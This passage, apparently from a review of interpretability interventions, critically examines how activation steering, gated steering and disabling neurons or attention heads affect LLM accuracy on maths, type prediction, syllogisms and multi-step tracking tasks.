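| GSM-Plus | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| GSM-Plus | Qwen3-4B | 65.6% | 80.4% |
| HARP | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| HARP | Qwen3-4B | 35.4% | 49.1% |

Llama gained 1.2 points on HARP, a set of problems from US mathematics competitions, while its average answer length grew from 366 to 750 tokens.

GSM-Plus is more relevant to brittleness because it consists of altered versions of GSM8K problems. Steering raised accuracy on GSM-Plus but did not consistently make the models less sensitive to the alterations. Llama scored 6.4 points lower on GSM-Plus than on GSM8K without steering, and 12.6 points lower with it. For Qwen, steering shrank the gap slightly, from 10.6 to 9.4 points. These gaps are not flip rates, because some of the alterations change the numbers or the calculation. Still, an intervention that made processing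 less brittle should have narrowed the gap in both models.

### What the steering repaired

The steered models wrote short derivations even though Llama's prompt ended with "Give me the answer directly" and Qwen's included an instruction not to show any working. In one example, half of Mary's 30 sheep each give 1 kg of milk a day, and the others each give 2 kg. Llama answered "15 kg" without steering. With steering, it began with "To find the total milk collected", worked out 15 kg and 30 kg for the two halves, and added them to get 45 kg.

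In the configuration that Dutta and colleagues show for Llama, all the steered heads were in the last layer. No later attention layer uses their output, so changing it can only affect which token the model writes next. Steering therefore could not have improved the arithmetic inside a forward pass. It changed the written text, and the model then continued from that text, as it does with any chain of thought.

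The strengths also make it unlikely that steering corrected a small error and restored the heads' normal behaviour on successful problems. It looks more like steering forced a choice of opening words. The chosen strengths were 15.66 standard deviations for Llama and 25.53 for Qwen. When successes and failures are equally numerous, their averages can be at most two standard deviations apart, so the shift for Llama was at least 7.8 times the distance between them. In the two-number example, a shift of 7.8 times that distance would move (0.8, −0.6) to about (8.6, 15).

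In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar effect. They subtracted Llama-3.1-8B's average activation under a direct-answer prompt from its average under a step-by-step prompt, and added the difference only while the model chose its first token. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.5% to 68.4%. The same method did not improve Qwen3-4B's accuracy, which stayed at about 34.5%.

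Steering features from a sparse autoencoder worked better. Steering one feature raised Llama to 73.3%, and steering five raised Qwen3-4B to 60.0%. In Llama, steering changed the most likely first token from "$" to "Let". Llama's feature was more active under step-by-step prompts than under direct ones, but within either kind of prompt it was no more active on right answers than on wrong ones. The feature seems to control whether the model works through the problem but to have little to do with whether the working is correct.

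The different baselines support this explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) and *Token Signature* (2025) also tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, with different prompts. The numbers in brackets are again average tokens:

| Study | Direct answer | Steered | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* | 9% (about 1) | not tested | 85% (179) |
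| *Token Signature* | 14.3% (12) | not tested | 81.2% (219) |
| He, Xiong and colleagues | 24.5% (17) | 68.4% (88) | 79.3% (234) |
| Dutta and colleagues | 66.8% (93) | 83.7% (143) | 83.4% |

A model that answers without writing out any working gets perhaps one problem in seven right. In the COMPASS experiments, unsteered Llama scored 66.8% and used 93 tokens per answer, so it was often ignoring the request for a direct answer. If bare answers are right 14% of the time and derivations 84% of the time, it was already writing derivations for roughly three quarters of the problems, and steering only had to make it do so for the remaining quarter.

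Length alone does not make answers accurate, though. When He, Xiong and colleagues suppressed 25 reasoning-related features in Qwen3-4B while it reasoned in writing, its answers stayed about the same length, but accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%.

### What a request for brief reasoning would bring

COMPASS reached about the same accuracy as written reasoning with much shorter answers, and presents this as an advantage. But its prompts for written reasoning did not generally ask for short answers. The Llama prompt asked for a concise solution only for simple problems, and for a series of headed steps for the rest. COMPASS did not test a prompt that asks for short working on every problem.

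Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested such prompts on GSM8K with smaller models. These are their results for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Request | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.3% | 220 |
| The same, plus "Be concise" | 78.2% | 168 |
| The same, plus fewer words and more compact expressions | 79.2% | 144 |
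| Only key steps, in short plain words | 73.6% | 102 |
| As few words as possible | 35.0% | 50 |

The third prompt cut the tokens by about a third without reducing accuracy. This 3-billion-parameter model scored 79.2% with 144 tokens, while the steered model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 83.7% with 143. In the *Token Signature* experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model had scored only 8.3% when answering directly, so it kept nearly all of the benefit of reasoning when the prompt included one added sentence about brevity.

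Llama-3.1-8B scores 79% to 85% with ordinary written reasoning, using roughly 180 to 230 tokens. Asking the smaller model for compact wording shortened its answers by a third without harming accuracy. If the same request worked as well on Llama-3.1-8B, it would reach the same accuracy with about 120 to 155 tokens. COMPASS falls within these ranges, so by this estimate, adding one sentence to the prompt would produce most of the 16.9-point gain, and perhaps all of it.

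Prompting looks less favourable for other models. The same request for compact wording cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 84.4% to 78.8%. Steering left Qwen3-4B's accuracy only 2.5 points below its accuracy with full written reasoning, so steering may preserve slightly more accuracy than prompting for that model. Two models specialised in mathematics hardly shortened their answers whatever the prompt said, so steering might be useful for such models.

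A fair test would compare accuracy at equal length. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tried 31 prompts, including ones asking for bullet points, only numbers or reasoning in Chinese, and found that almost all fell on one curve of accuracy against length. Drawing the same curve for Llama could show whether COMPASS lies above it. Beating one long chain of thought would not be enough, because *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors on GSM8K and MATH-500 when prompted for reasoning of intermediate length.

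Anyone who can steer a model can usually edit its prompt too, which is much easier to do and to undo. A steering method for maths problems should therefore have to beat the best short prompt, rather than one that tells the model not to show its working. Some users also don't want an explanation, and when Qwen3-4B writes a derivation after being told not to, it is no longer following the instruction, even if its answer is right.

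Triggering written steps cannot explain the effects of steering in every case. On syllogisms, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that written reasoning scored 12% to 64% lower than steering, in relative terms. Its steering used small trained modules rather than a fixed vector, but the next case used the same subtraction of averages.

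### Restoring type predictions in code

In languages such as Python and TypeScript, programmers can label a variable with its type, such as whole number or text, or leave the label out. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) had models fill in missing labels. The models write the type immediately, without reasoning first, so steering cannot help by getting them to write out their reasoning.

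The researchers started with real programs for which the model predicted the right type. They then made random edits that don't change a program's behaviour or the correct type, such as renaming variables, renaming types or deleting other type labels. They stopped as soon as the model got the answer wrong, so in every resulting example the edits turned a right prediction into a wrong one. In one program, renaming the variable "config" to a meaningless placeholder changed the prediction from "dict", Python's type for a lookup table, to "Repository", a type the model made up.

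To build the vector, Lucchetti and Guha took hundreds of pairs of original and edited programs and averaged the difference in activations at the last token before the missing type. They added a vector to each of five neighbouring layers, and tested five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. On TypeScript programs with all kinds of edits, steering repaired 50% to 60% of the failures, depending on the model, and up to 80% when the only edits were renamed types. It worked best in the later middle layers, and steering five layers worked better than steering one or three.

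A random vector did much worse, so not just any disturbance would have produced the right answer. The vector is also unlikely to have worked by promoting one popular type, because no type was the correct answer in more than four of each model's 100 test cases. Vectors built from TypeScript programs worked almost as well on Python, and vice versa, so their effect did not depend much on the syntax of either language.

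Lucchetti and Guha also compared steering with a prompt containing two solved examples of edited programs. The prompt almost always repaired fewer failures. But the comparison favours steering, because the vector came from hundreds of pairs and they used the layer where steering worked best on the test programs. They did not test a prompt that told the model to ignore names and look at how the program uses each variable. The result suggests that a couple of examples are a poor substitute for steering on this task, but a better prompt might match it.

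Some of the failures were also vague answers rather than errors. A model might predict "dict" where the programmer had written a more specific type, and the program would still pass an automatic type check. Steering repaired fewer cases in groups where more of the original predictions passed this check (a correlation of −0.69). It was better at removing errors than at making vague but acceptable answers more precise.

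Han and colleagues used nearly the same method on maths problems, with much less success. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the type failures need the same correction, which is to rely less on names and more on how the program uses the variable. Averaging preserves this shared correction better than the more varied corrections that maths problems may need. A type is also only a few tokens long, while a maths solution gives the model many more chances to go wrong after the steering has taken effect. To create the failures, Lucchetti and Guha stopped at the first edit that caused an error. This left the model close to the right answer, which may also have helped.

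The repair rate of 50% to 60% comes from test sets that contain only failures, so it doesn't measure how often steering makes a correct label wrong. Every failing program came from an original that the model had labelled correctly, so the researchers could have measured this damage rate with little extra work by steering the model on the originals too.

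## Steering only when a failure is predicted

A gate determines, for each input, whether to steer or in which direction, which can limit how often a fixed vector turns right answers into wrong ones. But gates also make errors, and in one well-known case the gate may account for nearly all of the improvement.

### How a gate's mistakes affect accuracy

In the earlier example, a model was right 80% of the time and an intervention's repairs and damage cancelled out at 2.4 percentage points each. If a gate flags 70% of the inputs the model would get wrong and 20% of those it would get right, we can steer only the flagged inputs. The misses reduce the repairs to 0.7 × 2.4 = 1.7 points. The false alarms cause 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.5 points of damage, so accuracy rises by 1.2 points.

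In general, if the gate flags a share h of the failures and a share f of the successes, then

net change = (1 − a) · h · r − a · f · d

where a is the original accuracy and r and d are the repair and damage rates of steering without a gate. A gate that flags inputs at random has h = f, so it shrinks the repairs and the damage by the same factor. Even a perfect gate would gain only 2.4 points in this example, because it can't make the vector repair more answers.

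Steering may not work equally well on flagged and unflagged inputs, though the formula assumes it does. The correct answers that a gate flags by mistake are probably less robust than the others, so steering may be more likely to make them wrong.

### Syllogisms that separate validity from plausibility

The best-known gated method for reasoning comes from Valentino and colleagues, who published it at the AAAI conference in 2026. They wanted to reduce content effects, which occur when the plausibility of an argument influences a model's judgement of whether it is logically valid. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms by filling logical templates with nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The syllogisms come in four kinds:

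| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits. | All apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. |
| Invalid | All apples are edible fruits and all apples are fruits, so all edible fruits are fruits. | All apples are institutions and all vegetations are institutions, so all apples are vegetations. |

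The model classifies each argument as valid or invalid, and accuracy is the share it classifies correctly. The content effect is the average of the differences in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments, and between valid and invalid arguments at each level of plausibility. A model whose answers did not depend on content and did not favor "valid" or "invalid" would have a content effect of zero.

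This measure can't distinguish a model that calls every plausible argument valid and every implausible one invalid from a model that answers "valid" to everything. Both get 50% accuracy and the same large content effect, although the second model ignores content. A fall in the content effect can therefore mean that the model has stopped favouring one answer, even if plausibility sways it as much as before.

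Valentino and colleagues also combine the two measures by dividing accuracy by the content effect. This ratio is very sensitive when the content effect is small. For Qwen 2.5 7B, steering raised the ratio from 16.5 to 93.7 but accuracy only from 88.9% to 89.9%. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition on the same kind of syllogism, reports a similar problem with the competition's ranking score, which can heavily penalise systems with high accuracy and little content effect when the sample is small.

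### What fixed vectors did

Valentino and colleagues built each model's vector in the usual way, from training arguments it judged correctly and ones it misjudged. They added it at the last token of the prompt, in the third quarter of the layers, where probes read validity and plausibility best. These are the results for prompts without worked examples:

| Model | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
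| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8%, no gain | 17.5, no gain |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.3% → 74.1% | 32.4 → 20.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75.7% → 77.8% | 14.4 → 12.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3%, no gain | 7.1, no gain |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |

Each steered result uses the strength between −3 and 3 that gave the best ratio of accuracy to content effect. Zero was one of the options, so the ratio could not get worse, but accuracy could, as it did for Gemma 2 9B. In the most extreme case, with four worked examples in the prompt, steering cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 40.6% to 30.7% and still counted as a slight improvement. Both figures are below the 50% that guessing would give, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

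In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two models that did not respond, a negative strength raised accuracy on valid arguments and a positive strength raised it on invalid ones. The vector seems to push the model towards answering "valid" or "invalid" regardless of the argument. This helps a model that gives one answer too often, which may partly explain Llama 3.2 1B's large gain. If a model's errors are more evenly balanced, the same push corrects errors on one type of argument but causes them on the other.

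### A gate that chooses the direction

If a push in one direction helps on valid arguments and a push in the other helps on invalid ones, a gate that recognises valid arguments could choose between them. Valentino and colleagues call their version K-CAST. It works as follows:

1. Store the model's activation on each training argument, labelled valid or invalid.
2. For a new argument, find the stored activations that point in the most similar directions.
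3. Take a majority vote among their labels.
4. Subtract the steering vector if the vote is "valid", and add it if the vote is "invalid".

An earlier method, CAST, keeps only an average activation for each label. Valentino and colleagues adapted it to choose the direction in the same way, and compared the two on the models that had not responded to a fixed vector:

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
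|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without steering | 77.8% | 85.3% |
| With CAST | 81.0% | 85.9% |
| With K-CAST | 92.6% | 85.3% |
| Content effect without steering | 17.5 | 7.1 |
| With CAST | 15.7 | 4.4 |
| With K-CAST | 4.0 | 5.2 |

K-CAST raised Llama's accuracy by almost 15 points, so it must have corrected at least two thirds of the wrong answers. Qwen's accuracy did not change.

### How well the method carries over

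Valentino and colleagues checked whether steering harms other abilities, but only with fixed vectors and on three models. One check used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Steering raised perplexity by 2% to 4% for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For Gemma 2 9B, it raised perplexity by about 9% on English and German text and 12% on Chinese.

The other check was on two reasoning tasks that were not used to build the vectors. ProntoQA requires true-or-false deductions from several premises, and Rulebreakers tests whether a model can identify formally valid inferences that conflict with the facts.

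| Model | ProntoQA | Rulebreakers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6% → 53.6% | 40.2% → 38.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2% → 52.2% | 92.0% → 85.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.6% → 56.4% | 88.2% → 88.2% |

The two gains on ProntoQA start close to chance, so they are weak evidence that steering improves deduction in general. Gemma's losses are larger than either gain. Vectors built with the original prompt still reduced content effects when tested with several paraphrases of it, which matters for a method meant to make models less brittle.

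These checks reveal little about K-CAST, because its gate triggers steering on every input. It would classify even a cookery recipe as "valid" or "invalid" and steer accordingly, so an operator would need a second gate to recognise syllogisms.

Cho and Kweon (2026), in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, built a similar nearest-neighbour gate that determines at each token whether to steer, and tested it on identifying logical fallacies. The gate fired on 98% of tokens, so it was hardly different from steering all the time, and it reduced the preference for the correct option in both Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-7B. The stored activations came from short conclusion sentences, while the task used longer text of another kind, and the gate classified almost all of it as needing steering.

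Cho and Kweon did find a gain for Qwen3-8B on syllogisms similar to the stored ones. Removing the direction for believability from the model's activations raised its accuracy from 97.5% to 100%, which is one more correct answer on the 40 test syllogisms.

### Steering compared with reading out the gate

K-CAST's gate learns from labels marking each argument as valid or invalid, which is the same judgment the model has to make. When the gate classifies an argument as valid, the steering pushes the model towards answering "valid", so a strong enough push would make the model repeat the gate's classification. The natural baseline is to use that classification as the answer, without steering. Valentino and colleagues compare K-CAST with the unsteered model and with CAST, but their comparison omits the gate's own accuracy.

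With two possible answers, steering is more accurate than the gate alone only if the steered model corrects more of the gate's mistakes than it adds. Suppose the gate is right 95% of the time, and the steered model gets 4% of those cases wrong. This loses 3.8 percentage points of accuracy, so the model would have to correct 76% of the gate's mistakes to break even. That could happen if the model and the gate made different mistakes and steering changed the model's answer only in close calls, but this has to be measured.

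*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests a related method. Its probes for validity, trained on the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were about 95% accurate on English syllogisms, while K-CAST reached 92.6% on Llama 3.2 3B. This makes it quite possible that K-CAST did worse than its own gate, but doesn't prove it, because the models differ.

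The same paper also tested separate steering modules for valid and invalid arguments, using the true label to choose between them. Accuracy was then about 100% in six widely spoken languages besides English. Because the label was the correct answer, this result shows only that steering can make the model give a known answer almost every time. The remaining difficulty is determining whether an argument is valid without the label.

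A gate that predicts failure has the same problem on a question with only two possible answers. If a classifier correctly predicts that the model will wrongly answer "valid", the right answer must be "invalid", and software can flip the output without changing the activations. On an open-ended maths problem, knowing that the model will fail does not reveal the right answer, so steering can still help.

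### AdaRAS: predicting failure from the prompt

Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, tested this kind of gate on mathematics and programming. Their method, AdaRAS, steers neurons, which are the individual numbers in the middle of an MLP sublayer. They sampled several solutions to each of a few problems and paired right solutions with wrong ones. They averaged each neuron's activation over each solution and kept only neurons whose average was positive for right solutions and negative for wrong ones, or the reverse. The steering vector is made up of the 50 neurons with the largest differences between right and wrong solutions, about 0.03% of all neurons.

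The gate is a small classifier that uses activations from the prompt to predict whether the unsteered model will fail. On AIME problems, it assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success 83% of the time. It runs before the model has written anything, so it probably detects hard problems more than particular errors.

On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose on all ten benchmarks. The headline results are gains of more than 13 points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, but these test sets are tiny:

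| Right answers | AIME 2024 (23 problems) | AIME 2025 (22 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 9 |
| Random neurons | 8 | 6 |
| AdaRAS without the gate | 13 | 10 |
| AdaRAS | 14 | 12 |

With the gate, the model therefore solved one more problem on the first set and two more on the second. The gains on larger sets were smaller in percentage points: 5.3 on 150 other AIME problems, 1.6 on MATH-500 and 0.8 on GSM8K. Solutions stayed about the same length on most benchmarks, so longer output, which could explain much of COMPASS's gain, does not explain these gains.

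All of these results come from a single run per problem at temperature zero. When Dong and colleagues sampled four solutions per problem from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, steering raised accuracy from 60.9% to 62.0% on AIME 2024 and from 75.0% to 76.1% on AIME 2025, or one more correct answer in 92 attempts and one more in 88. In single runs, the same model had appeared to gain 8.7 and 13.6 points.

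In one comparison, the prompt also mattered more than the steering. Removing "Let's think step by step" lowered the unsteered model's score on AIME 2024 from 11 problems to 7, but raised its score on AIME 2025 from 9 to 11, where AdaRAS then brought no further improvement.

Dong and colleagues also added their gate to a rival method that uses a probe to choose neurons. Accuracy rose on six of the ten benchmarks and fell on the other four. Since the gate can only prevent steering, it must have blocked more corrections than new errors on those four. Running the gate takes only about a tenth of a second per question.

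### Correcting a solution that drifts

A gate that reads only the prompt can't react to a mistake halfway through a solution. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) describes MAGS, a method that checks selected attention heads at every token. To set up these checks, the method subtracts each head's average output on right solutions to a problem from its average on wrong solutions to the same problem. It then finds the few directions along which these differences are largest across problems.

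If a is the head's current output, μ its average on right solutions, and the rows of the matrix B are the chosen directions, the drift score is

‖B(a − μ)‖²

When the score exceeds a threshold, MAGS replaces the output with

a − α BᵀB(a − μ)

Suppose a head's output has two numbers, the average on right solutions is (2, 1), and wrong solutions differ from right ones only in the first number. If the current output is (5, 3), the drift score is (5 − 2)² = 9. With a threshold of 4 and α = 1, MAGS changes the output to (2, 3). An output of (3, 3) has a score of 1, so MAGS doesn't change it. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this correction can't overshoot the average, and it doesn't change the second number.

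However, the score doesn't depend on the sign of the deviation. An output of (−1, 3) also scores 9, so MAGS would pull it back even if moving in that direction were typical of success.

The threshold also leads to corrections in right solutions, contrary to what Li and colleagues suggest. They set it at a percentile of the scores from right solutions, so some tokens in those solutions exceed it by design. If the threshold were the 99th percentile, a right solution of 300 tokens would trigger about three corrections per head.

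MAGS raised accuracy for both models on all four benchmarks, two in mathematics and two in programming:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 47.8% → 53.0% | 61.4% → 64.8% |
| GSM8K | 86.0% → 86.7% | 89.9% → 91.3% |
| HumanEval | 56.1% → 60.4% | 56.0% → 60.4% |
| MBPP | 56.2% → 57.4% | 58.7% → 60.4% |

The size of these gains is uncertain. Llama's 53.0% on MATH-500 is the best score from six combinations of steering strength and number of heads, all tried on the test problems. Two combinations reached 53.0%, and the other four scored between 49.2% and 50.2%, a gain of only 7 to 12 problems out of 500. The 95% confidence intervals with and without MAGS overlap on every benchmark. This overlap does not rule out a real effect, because both versions answered the same problems. Counting how many wrong answers MAGS corrected and how many right answers it made wrong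 would be a more sensitive test.

The strongest argument for MAGS is that it seems hard to choose bad settings for it. Inference-time intervention, which uses fixed vectors, scored from 21.4% to 49.8% on MATH-500 depending on its settings. It also lowered Gemma's HumanEval score from 56.0% to 46.3%, while MAGS raised it. But on maths problems with Gemma, inference-time intervention did about as well as MAGS, scoring 64.6% on MATH-500 and matching its 91.3% on GSM8K. Li and colleagues did not compare MAGS with a version that corrects the same heads at every token, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the gate and how much from the gentler correction.

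### Steering, written reasoning and fine-tuning on syllogisms

*Abstract Activation Spaces* drops the separate gate and computes a different correction for each syllogism. It pairs sentences such as "All flowers need water" with abstract versions such as "All X need Y". Small networks called Abstractors learn to predict, from the model's activation on the ordinary version, what the activation on an abstract one would be. If â is the prediction and a the current activation, steering blends them:

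ã = (1 − α) a + α â

The paper compares this with written reasoning and with fine-tuning, which here trains a small set of additional weights. Its score is accuracy × (1 − belief bias). Belief bias is the gap in accuracy between arguments whose validity matches their plausibility and arguments where the two conflict. Unlike Valentino and colleagues' content effect, it is zero for a model that always answers "valid". The scores on English syllogisms, as percentages, were:

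| Model | No intervention | Written reasoning | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 94.8 | 88.1 |

Steering and fine-tuning performed similarly, and both did far better than written reasoning. Written reasoning was at a disadvantage because it used no training examples and its prompt asked for only a few sentences, while steering and fine-tuning both learned from well over a thousand labelled syllogisms. Still, the models often wrote a plausible-sounding argument for the wrong verdict, and a longer answer would not necessarily have prevented that.

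The paper attributes the gains from steering to removing content, but this does not seem to be the whole explanation, because steered models did better on ordinary syllogisms than unsteered models did on abstract ones. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 83% of the abstract syllogisms without steering and about 96% of the ordinary ones with it. The likely reason is that the Abstractors also learned from validity labels. Training moved each prediction towards an abstract example with the same validity and away from one with the opposite validity, using only examples the model had judged correctly. An Abstractor could therefore learn to recognise valid arguments and produce the activation that leads to the answer "valid". The probes did nearly as well in English without any steering, at about 95%.

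Teams in the 2026 competition also favoured fine-tuning over steering. In *AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) tried prompting, steering and fine-tuning. They got their best result by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on written reasoning and abstract symbols. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached 96.3% accuracy by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms with placeholders instead of real nouns.

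*YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) did even better with a much simpler approach. It used text patterns and a language model to convert each syllogism to its logical form, then looked the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. The system achieved a perfect combined score, but few other reasoning tasks have such a table.

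## Disabling or retraining the faulty components

Besides steering a suspect component, researchers can switch it off while the model runs, retrain it, or rebuild the model so that early layers can use results from later layers.

### Silencing neurons: 9.8 and 9.11

Each neuron k in an MLP sublayer has a fixed output vector vₖ, and its activation mₖ determines how much of that vector it adds to the residual stream:

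MLP(h) = Σ mₖ(h) vₖ

Silencing a neuron means setting mₖ to zero, which removes its term from the sum. Knowing what neurons respond to helps in choosing which ones to silence. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published machine-written descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their research lab, Transluce, built these descriptions into Monitor, a 2024 tool that groups the neurons active on a prompt and lets the user suppress a group.

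Transluce's best-known example is the model's error of ranking 9.11 above 9.8. Monitor linked the error to neurons associated with Bible verses and dates, where 11 comes after 8 (verse 9:11 follows verse 9:8, and September 11 follows September 8). Transluce reported that silencing the Bible-verse neurons raised accuracy on number comparisons by 21 percentage points. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce, a Letter from the Founders*, a reader describes a similar fix. Llama had counted zero r's in "berry", but gave the right answer, two, after the reader silenced neurons related to currency and Indian cities, contexts where "Rs" means rupees.

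The significance of the 21 points depends on the test set. If the larger number always has fewer decimal places, as in 9.8 and 9.11, a model can score well by picking the shorter number. The test also needs pairs like 9.2 and 9.31, where the longer number is larger and silencing might cause errors. The specific numbers matter too, because the model makes the error on some pairs but not on similar ones. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tried five pairs on the same model in a question-and-answer format. The model got 9.8 versus 9.11 and 10.9 versus 10.11 wrong, but 8.7 versus 8.12 right.

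Sandoval also tried to repair the error by steering eight neurons that were more active in the failing format, but this never worked. Replacing the attention output at layer 10 with the output from a successful format fixed the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11, but not that of 10.9 with 10.11. The 1,000 successes he reports are repeats of one prompt at temperature zero, so they amount to little more than one observation. The paper is also inconsistent about which format works. Its main text describes "Q: ... A:" as always failing, while an appendix gives it as the prompt that always succeeds.

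Even if silencing the Bible-verse neurons does improve performance, that would not show that they are the root cause of the errors. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such errors to tokenization, since a model that receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11" may compare the last tokens as whole numbers. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a solution by Qwen2.5-7B that treats .11 as greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. The Bible-verse neurons may contribute to this misreading of the digits after the decimal point, but a model could make the same mistake without them.

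The silenced neurons probably also do useful work. As Zhang and colleagues note in their survey, one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, so a label like "Bible verses" can be incomplete. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 questions compare decimals, and silencing the neurons gets 21 more of them right. If it also made about 20 of the other 9,900 answers wrong (0.2%), nearly all of that gain would be canceled. An operator could avoid most of this damage by silencing the neurons only when a question compares two decimals.

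### Attention heads that favour the wrong token

In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for faulty attention heads instead of neurons. They studied problems that need more steps than a model's training examples probably did, although each step is of a familiar kind. In one task, a coin starts heads up, as many as 50 named people each turn it over or leave it, and the model has to track which side is up. Lengthening a problem changes its meaning, but these failures also involve a skill that the model shows elsewhere.

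The errors were concentrated in a few places. On coin problems with 50 people, 79% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from writing the wrong person's name. This let Li and colleagues study the single token where a solution went wrong, as follows:

1. Collect ten places where the model wrote the right token and ten where it wrote the wrong one.
2. Set one head's output to zero at every position, and measure how far the probability of the model's original token falls.
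3. Repeat this for all 784 heads.
4. Compare the heads that matter most for the right tokens with those that matter most for the wrong ones.

If p(t) is the original probability of token t and p₋ᵢ(t) is its probability with head i disabled, the head's effect is

p(t) − p₋ᵢ(t)

A head that raises a wrong name's probability from 0.1 to 0.7 therefore has an effect of 0.6.

A few heads were essential for both right and wrong tokens, but most were essential for only one or the other. Disabling any one of four heads essential for wrong tokens raised the average probability of the right name by about 0.6. Li and colleagues describe a competition in which heads in the deeper layers carry both candidates, and those essential for wrong tokens strengthen the wrong candidate. When the researchers disabled one of these, the corrected predictions depended on almost the same heads as predictions that had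 been right from the start (14 of the top 15 were the same).

Picking the best of 784 heads on ten examples could easily select heads that had helped only by chance, so Li and colleagues tested their choices on 100 new errors and 300 new correct predictions from each of two tasks. Disabling the chosen heads still corrected errors and largely preserved the correct predictions.

However, a head that causes errors on one task can be essential on another. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling head 11 in layer 3 helps with a digit error in multiplication, but the coin task depends on that head, so removing it permanently would break the model's ability to do that task.

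### Correcting tokens at run time

Li and colleagues' method, test-time correction of reasoning (TCR), chooses which head to disable as the model writes. It first measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

summed over all tokens t. The method steps in when H exceeds 0.3, which is about the entropy when the model gives one token a probability of 91% and another 9%. A separate model with 0.5 billion parameters then reads the text so far and ranks 8 to 10 candidate heads. TCR disables the top three one at a time and takes a majority vote on the next token.

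These are the average accuracies on seven tasks, which include multiplication, counting objects and following short programs:

| Model | Unmodified | With TCR | With TCR, told where the errors are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | about 61% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.1% | 64.5% | 69.2% |

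Each task had only about 100 test problems, so many of the individual gains are uncertain. But accuracy rose in 33 of the 35 combinations of model and task, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The last column shows that detecting errors is a large part of the remaining difficulty. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote a wrong token on the coin task, the average entropy was only 0.097. Since entropy can't be negative, at most about a third of those errors could have exceeded the threshold of 0.3. The model was confident about most of its mistakes, so TCR did not intervene.

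Two controls suggest that the choice of head matters. One banned the model's first choice of token and sampled another, which barely helped on the coin task and made performance considerably worse on two others. The other disabled candidate heads at random, which worked less well than using the trained selector. TCR also beat DoLa, a method that contrasts the predictions of early and late layers. But the DoLa runs used a stronger repetition penalty, which hurts performance when the model has to repeat names and numbers.

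The experiments lack a simpler control, which would always take the most probable token at uncertain positions. The unmodified models sampled their tokens at random, at temperatures of 0.6 or 0.7, so voting among three predictions may remove some bad draws whichever heads are disabled. The control would show how much of the gain this explains.

The gains were smaller on Big-GSM, a version of GSM8K with longer problems. Without retraining the selector, TCR raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 52.7% to 54.4% and Phi-3-mini's from 52.5% to 53.9%. A simpler version of TCR disabled one head per task. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that can revise its own reasoning, it raised average accuracy on three tasks from 43.6% to 47.6% and made answers 14% shorter.

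### Retraining the model

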